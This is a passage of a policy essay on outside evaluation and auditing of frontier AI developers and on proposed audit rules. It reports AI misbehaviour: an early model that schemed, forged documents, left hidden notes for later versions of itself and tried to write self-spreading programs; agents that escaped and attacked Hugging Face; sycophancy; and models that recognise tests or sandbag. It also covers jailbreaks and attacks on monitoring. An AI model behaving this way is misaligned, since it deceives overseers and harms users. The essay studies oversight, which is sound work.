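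| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which it trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

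These terms fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

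OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on every request for further access, though Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions and delays. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models, even if it finds one to be dangerous. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report, including those results, and also hears disputes.

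Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, negotiated some protection. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything based on conversations with employees, unless it can establish the fact independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI wouldn't confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could not publish the claim. It could still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential.

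Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy than review. Mowshowitz makes the same point, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings could well improve OpenAI's models, perhaps more than a public report would, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they did.

Both companies' arrangements are too new to show whether they change models. Transluce's pilot will not finish until January 2027.

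### Flaws that developers fixed

The best evidence that outside testing changes deployed systems comes from 2025, when government testers found specific weaknesses in safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. An attacker could combine these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent to control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

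The UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by making engineering changes and to others by retraining its classifiers, separate programs that screen what people ask and what the model answers. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also credits the joint work with improving the safeguards.

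Anthropic reported a larger repair in the same year. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden questions. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place.

These accounts come mainly from the companies, which have no reason to publicize the reports they ignored. Still, the accounts describe changes to products already in use. The cost of changing the system, *C* in the earlier inequality, was low because closing a security hole takes some engineers' time and seldom makes the product less useful. A developer will therefore often do it without any threat of a penalty.

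Reviewers have also improved a developer's tests. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss and retrain it, so before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become by retraining it to be as capable as possible at tasks such as biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders have the computers to repeat such an experiment, so METR and other assessors reviewed OpenAI's method instead. OpenAI changed the final procedure because of their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. OpenAI published this response voluntarily, but the EU requires a similar one from online platforms. It was important to do the review before release because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

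### Two warnings before release

An evaluator who objects to a whole model asks much more of the developer. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later versions of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs.

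Anthropic did not release that version. It had already noticed that early versions were far too willing to follow harmful instructions, and traced this partly to a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. It restored the data, continued training and released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 after its own tests showed that the problem was largely gone. It also published Apollo's advice in the model's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks.

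Apollo judged an unfinished model that Anthropic was going to train further anyway, although the episode is sometimes described as an evaluator stopping a release. Anthropic's own staff had found related faults, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to Apollo. Apollo probably made it harder for Anthropic to treat the faults as minor. Anthropic made the final decision, relying on its own evidence that the later version was better.

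In April 2025, OpenAI was about to update GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, when some of its own expert testers warned that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. But the new version had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI released the update on 25 April. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising terrible ideas, and within days OpenAI went back to the previous version.

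The testers had noticed a harm that nobody was measuring, so their doubts carried less weight than the favourable test results. OpenAI later said that it had made the wrong decision and would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even without a clear measurement. Public complaints after release, rather than the testers' doubts, led OpenAI to change the deployed system. This was an internal review, so it is indirect evidence about outside evaluators, who would probably have found it even harder to persuade the company without measurements.

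### What METR's reviews changed in 2026

METR's reviews in 2026 changed what Anthropic wrote about its models, but there is less sign that they changed the models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic prepared a revised version during the review, and METR expected the public report to change accordingly.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, which concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research. METR thought the report did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too crude. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been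 in use for some time and nobody had reported it automating any key field of research.

METR's review gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw Opus 4.6. Judged only by whether the model changed, the review had no effect, but it exposed a weak argument that Anthropic might have used again for a more capable model. However, METR completed the review after the model's release, so if it had found a serious danger in May, people would already have been using the model for about three months.

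METR has also attacked the systems that are supposed to catch misbehaving AI agents. Its list of publications includes a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, in which a METR employee found several new vulnerabilities. Developers fixed vulnerabilities of this kind quickly in 2025, but someone would have to repeat the attacks to be sure that Anthropic fixed all of these.

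Some dangers arise long before there is a finished model to review. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents conspired during a test and escaped onto the open internet, and about 700 eventually took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Albergotti's *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (2026) describes METR's subsequent investigation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it was hoping to get employee-like access itself, but the argument is sound because a pre-release review cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

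### The withdrawal of June 2026

The most drastic consequence of any outside finding came from the US government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around the model's safeguards, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a government request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions. Amazon's own researchers had found the method (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

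Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred access for foreign nationals, even those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*).

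The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Under its agreement with the government, Anthropic had added safeguards that stop Fable 5 from answering some cybersecurity questions and pass them to an older, less capable model. Here an outside finding clearly changed a deployed system in less than three weeks. The change may have made attacks harder, though it presumably also inconvenienced people who ask such questions to defend their systems.

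The two sides disagree about whether such strong government action was necessary. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said that the company's reaction to the reported weaknesses had damaged officials' trust. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary because the government had run no formal tests and had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. It also noted that the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether safety was the real motive.

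The official may have been right about Anthropic's conduct, but Transformer's criticism of the procedure does not depend on that. Banks know the limits for their trading models in advance, and the European Central Bank gave them deadlines for corrections. Anthropic had about a day and no published standard to test Fable 5 against. One phone call from another company's chief executive seems to have mattered more than any evaluator's report.

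On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names the government had seen. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch. Two outside evaluators also examined the model. METR published its summary on the day of the limited launch, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists an assessment of deception and sabotage dated 9 July. But most customers waited nearly two weeks because of the government's request, not because of these evaluations.

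The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Its article and Conner's have the same author, so they should count as one opinion. The commerce secretary's words partly support this description, because he said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it objects to the secrecy and the lack of court review.

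The episode shows that a government can impose a binding consequence on a frontier developer very quickly. It made both *p* and *F* in the earlier inequality large. But a developer that does not know which finding will trigger the penalty cannot direct its effort at that danger, and may instead work on staying on good terms with officials.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these reviews depend partly on how a model behaves during testing. Frontier models can sometimes detect that a situation is artificial, for instance when a fictional company's e-mails are too tidy or an opportunity to misbehave is too convenient. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will get a better result than its usual behavior warrants. A model may also deliberately underperform to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

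Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 2% of other situations. An evaluator runs 1,000 tests. If the model recognises none of them, the evaluator will see about 20 cases of misbehaviour. If it recognises 90%, only 100 tests are informative, and there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that the evaluator sees no misbehaviour. If it recognises 99%, only ten are informative, and that chance rises to 82%. Running more tests of the same kind helps only a little, because the model will recognise most of those as well.

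It is much harder to remove every sign that a situation is a test than to remove the asking price from a home-valuation model's data. Misbehavior in a test is still evidence of a problem, though the model may only have been playing along with an obviously fictional scenario. Good behavior is weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests, because the model may have recognized that it was being tested.

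A model's apparent awareness of being tested has already stopped one review from reaching a conclusion. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo Research ran preliminary tests on an early version. It found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's real tendencies without a lot more work, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. Apollo was right not to present its preliminary result as reassurance, but no rule required Anthropic to wait for a full assessment, so it released the model on the basis of its other evidence.

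Evaluators can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for remarks about being tested. OpenAI has given some testers access to it for this reason. The method fails if the model recognises a test without mentioning it there. Goodfire and others study the calculations inside models, and their work may eventually help detect such unwritten recognition.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will also examine whether models have tried to undermine the company's control during ordinary internal work, where they have no staged test to recognise. Finding no attempts there would be more convincing than finding none in a staged test, as long as OpenAI's monitoring would have caught one. In October 2026, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had spent three weeks attacking that monitoring and had found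 several new ways to defeat it.

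## Design features for frontier AI audits

A frontier developer that disagrees with its outside evaluator can usually release the model anyway. Some reformers propose deeper private audits, while others want the government to license the auditors or put its own inspectors inside the companies. Experience in lending, banking and online platforms suggests eight features that help a review change a system, and neither of the two most detailed proposals includes all eight.

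### Private audits at four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a favourable finding about one product can mislead. The public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a less restricted version, engineers may loosen a filter the week after the test, and a thief who copies the model can run it without any filter.

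Each audit would have a stated level of assurance. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests from outside, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
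| 3 | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; also checks on hardware and unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They want insurers and government buyers to demand audits. They also want a new body to inspect the auditors, with the power to withdraw their credentials. They base this proposal on the board that has overseen US financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

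Contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, among others, and these organisations could gain business from it. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, runs a non-profit that promotes such audits. It has raised $7.5 million, some from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers to leave developers more discretion over which outside assessments to combine.

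### Private verifiers with a government licence

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under it, the Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations". A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety plans.

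The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, meaning an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether they were adequate.

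A developer that refused access or failed to answer could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no such fine for a developer that answers but rejects the corrections, though later regulations might make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed, and the developer could challenge either. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This might prevent another improvised withdrawal like that of Claude Fable 5 in June.

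OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the first time it has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The sponsors say one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). That standard would override much of California's and New York's frontier safety laws. Some groups had already opposed a draft released in June, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late unless developers keep records as they make decisions and the verification is truly independent.

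States have preferred to reward companies that volunteer for verification. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, wants companies that opt in to receive some legal protection (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). Connecticut's pilot scheme will approve up to five verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit (Fathom). In September, California's governor signed laws that create a framework for verifiers and a register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). AI safety groups supported the verifier bill, SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it, according to a California State Assembly committee.

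### Public inspectors

Government inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect for contracts. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for federal agencies to publish, within six months, a scale of hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed mandatory Department of Energy tests before a powerful model goes on sale (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

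An inspectorate would need experts, and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. A new administration could also weaken it, as happened to bank supervision in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a compromise that the industry and the administration might both accept, a regulator resembling FINRA. FINRA is a private body that regulates US stockbrokers under government oversight and can pay its staff more than a public agency can.

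### The two detailed proposals compared

| Feature | Brundage and colleagues | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider decides who is covered | Only where a buyer, insurer or government demands an audit | Yes, by computing power, revenue and spending |
| Harm limits fixed before testing | The auditor sets criteria in advance | The verifier proposes tests when it applies for its licence; benefits must exceed catastrophic risk |
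| Search for less harmful alternatives | No | No |
| Stated performance tolerance | No | No |
| Reviewers assigned and paid through a pool | Not yet, but they want other payment models urgently | No, the developer hires the verifier |
| Power to restrict use | No | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Retest of the deployed version | Yes, from level 2 | When the verifier learns of a relevant change, or when officials order it |
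| Publication with a duty to answer | A public summary | A redacted public report; the answer goes to the verifier and officials |

The last row matters because under the bill the public would see the verifier's recommendations but not necessarily the developer's reply. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, required X to publish which recommendations it refused.

### A less harmful version of a frontier model

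A lender's less harmful alternative is usually a model with different inputs or settings. A frontier developer has three main ways to make one:

- **Different training.** It can remove detailed material on dangerous pathogens from the data, or stop rewarding the model for passing a test by cheating.
- **Stronger safeguards.** It can screen questions and answers more strictly, watch AI agents more closely, or make them ask a person before an irreversible step.
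- **Narrower access.** It can offer risky abilities only to verified users, release the model in stages, or decline to let people download it.

Anthropic has already used all three. It trained Claude Opus 4 further before release, and it suspended Fable 5, then restored it with stronger safeguards.

A frontier developer usually has several intermediate versions of a model and can change a filter or an access rule in days, but it can't train 10,000 models and pick the safest, as Laufer and colleagues did with small credit models. So a reviewer could reasonably require a wide search among safeguards and access rules, and ask for retraining only when these aren't enough.

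The harms are also more varied than a gap in approval rates. A strict cybersecurity filter hinders both attackers and the people who defend hospital networks, and closer monitoring lets the developer see more of a customer's work. A report on alternatives should therefore list the main effects separately instead of combining them into one score.

If no one has a duty to look for safer alternatives, a model can pass the bill's test and still be needlessly dangerous. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $100 billion and its expected catastrophic harm is $90 billion. It passes because the benefits are larger. A better filter that cut the harm to $10 billion and the benefits to $98 billion would leave society $78 billion better off. But the verifier only has to recommend corrections that a model needs in order to pass, so it would not have to recommend the filter.

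### One release under two kinds of review

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is very good at biology. Before testing, the reviewer decides that the model may give dangerous help in no more than five of 1,000 expert attempts. The developer says it will accept a drop of up to three percentage points in the share of legitimate biology questions the model answers well. They test four versions of the model. All the figures are invented.

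| Version | Successful attacks in 1,000 | Legitimate questions answered well | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 95% | – |
| Stronger filter | 3 | 93% | $20m |
| Retrained without some pathogen data | 4 | 94% | $60m |
| Full biology answers for verified laboratories only | 2 | 88% | $35m |

Under advisory review, the developer can publish the report and still release the baseline. If it sees a 10% chance that this will cost it $50 million in lost customers and lawsuits, the expected penalty is $5 million. The filter costs $20 million, so a developer that cares only about money keeps the baseline. It would have added a $2 million filter voluntarily, much as developers made cheap repairs in 2025.

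Under binding review, the developer cannot sell the baseline, so it picks the filter, the cheapest version that meets the limit and stays within its tolerance. The reviewer runs the same tests and writes the same report whether or not the review is binding.

A month later the reviewer repeats the attacks on the product that customers use. Engineers left the filter off on one route, and 25 of 1,000 attempts through it succeed. The developer would probably fix this too under an advisory review, since the fix takes little work, but a binding review would require it to close the route until the fix was in place.

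Binding review also makes the reviewer's mistakes more expensive. If the 40 "successful" attacks only produced information from ordinary textbooks, the developer spends $20 million for nothing. A version that gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, twice the limit, would still pass by chance about 7% of the time. The developer should therefore be able to appeal quickly, and the reviewer should publish what counted as a success.

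### Limits without loss data

A bank learns within a year whether its trading losses exceed its model's estimate too often. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe that way. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the true risk is 1% a year and 99% if it is 0.1%. Ten quiet years would therefore hardly distinguish the two risks, so the bill's comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk will rest largely on judgement.

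Reviewers can measure precursors to a disaster, such as how often attacks on the safeguards succeed or how much of an AI agent's rule-breaking the monitoring catches. An outsider can set limits for these in advance. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that there is little expert consensus on the key risks. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough.

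Developers currently normally set the limits that a model must meet. Uncertainty about where those limits belong is a good reason to revise them often and treat a near miss with caution, but it doesn't justify choosing them after seeing the results, when everyone knows which limit would let the model through.

The bill lets each verifier propose its own tests, subject to government approval and minimum requirements. If those requirements are low, developers could shop for the verifier with the easiest tests, as issuers shopped for credit ratings. A common set of compulsory tests would prevent the worst of this, and verifiers could still add their own.

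The performance tolerance, which sets how much performance a developer must give up for a less harmful model, also needs to change for frontier AI. A lender can reasonably refuse a large loss of accuracy for a small reduction in a gap between groups, but a frontier developer should not be able to keep a version that helps people make biological weapons because the safer one answers 7% fewer questions. The tolerance should apply only when a developer chooses among versions that are already within the harm limit, and it should be larger when the remaining harm is more serious. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a single tolerance, so a developer would need a separate one for each of a few important uses.

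### Models that change within weeks

A report every six months may describe a model that is no longer in use, as happened with Upstart's monitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest approvals that lapse automatically when something important changes. At level 2, the auditor would also compare a statistical signature of the audited model with that of the deployed one to check that they match. Automatic tests could cover small updates, leaving people to examine new models, new tools and serious incidents. Agreeing on which changes are important is difficult, because a small change to a filter can matter more than a new version number.

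The bill requires a supplementary report within seven days after a verifier concludes that an earlier finding no longer holds. This requirement works only if the verifier learns about the change that invalidated the finding. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment by outsiders with employee-like access, who would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate urgent problems. Such assessors are much more likely to notice when someone switches off a filter.

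Legal coverage can also go out of date. The bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending are hard to dispute, unlike a New York employer's opinion of how much its recruiters rely on a score. But officials could only raise the thresholds, not lower them. If a developer learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

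### Few reviewers, and who assigns them

The experiment in Gujarat suggests that reviewers are more honest when the firm neither picks nor pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, because developers now select their own. However, Gujarat had many auditors. If only three organisations can test a model for deception, and one is excluded because it recently worked for the developer, only two remain for a random draw.

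Central payment works even with two reviewers, because neither depends on the developer for its fee. Repeat checks also work with two. The bill would let officials order a second assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which would be close to the repeat measurements in Gujarat if a different team did it. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to increase the supply of reviewers, and letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor. A pool could start with central payment and repeat checks, then add random assignment once there are enough reviewers.

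The power to restrict use may be the most useful feature to copy, but the bill provides too few intermediate steps. The European Central Bank could set deadlines, limit a model's use or demand more capital. The commerce secretary could also impose partial restrictions, but only once a catastrophic risk was imminent. A developer with serious but less urgent problems would face little more than a critical report. A regulator with intermediate powers could freeze the number of users, require a particular safeguard or bar the model from doing further AI research until the developer fixed the problem. It could also set numerical targets that a court would enforce, as in Meta's settlement over housing ads.

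### Cost, secrecy and delay

Cost is the weakest objection to auditing the largest developers. A developer that barely meets the bill's highest revenue threshold earns about $1.7 billion a year, so a $5 million audit would cost 0.3% of its revenue. The scarce resource is the time of expert reviewers and of the engineers who answer their questions. That scarcity is a good reason to reserve the deepest audits for a few companies, as the bill does.

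Reviewers can examine developers' secrets, and details that could help attackers defeat a safeguard, without publishing them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors work on company premises or divide the most sensitive material among separate teams. They also recommend that the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, receive the full report. The bill requires developers to justify their redactions and lets officials review any that seem too broad. The public would still have to take much of the evidence on trust, as it did with METR's report on Anthropic's research speed.

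Critics also worry that reviews will delay useful models and give an advantage to developers in countries that don't require reviews. A level 2 audit takes months, and waiting for one before every update would be intolerable. But most of the work can be done well before release. A reviewer who has followed the training and already examined the company's controls needs to test only what is new, and the law can set a deadline. Some delay will remain, and for a model over the harm limit, delay is the purpose of the review. The argument about foreign competitors is stronger, because no national reviewer can bind a developer that never sells in its country.

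### Capture and false assurance

Any of these reviewers could serve someone else's interests. A private verifier may want its contract renewed, an inspector may hope for a job at the company, and a government may use its power against a developer it dislikes. The choice of reviewers is also political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.

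Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside the AI and auditing industries a significant share of seats on the body that oversees auditors, and let several governments appoint and remove its members. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether verifiers are really independent. Such reports make capture easier to see but don't remove the incentive for it, so they work best when verifiers are paid from a pool.

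Legal rewards can make capture worse. The 2025 version of California's bill would have given civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). This would have made a lenient certificate very valuable to a developer. The FRONTIER Act instead protects the verifier from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, so that the risk of being sued doesn't deter it from examining dangerous models. The verifier could still lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved inadequately safe and it had not recommended sufficient corrections. This gives it a reason to be strict, and perhaps to recommend more corrections than necessary.

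An audit can also lead people to trust a model they should not trust. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. A developer could deliberately design a model to behave better when it detects a test, and models can also recognise tests on their own. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko raises the concern that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

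An audit's conclusion should state the audit's limits. A level 1 auditor could write that three weeks of outside testing found no evidence of a particular ability, and that the testing would not have caught deliberate concealment. Specialists will read that sentence, but many customers will notice only the word "audited". Legislators could reduce the damage by giving no legal protection to companies for audits at the lower levels, where the auditor assumes the company is honest.
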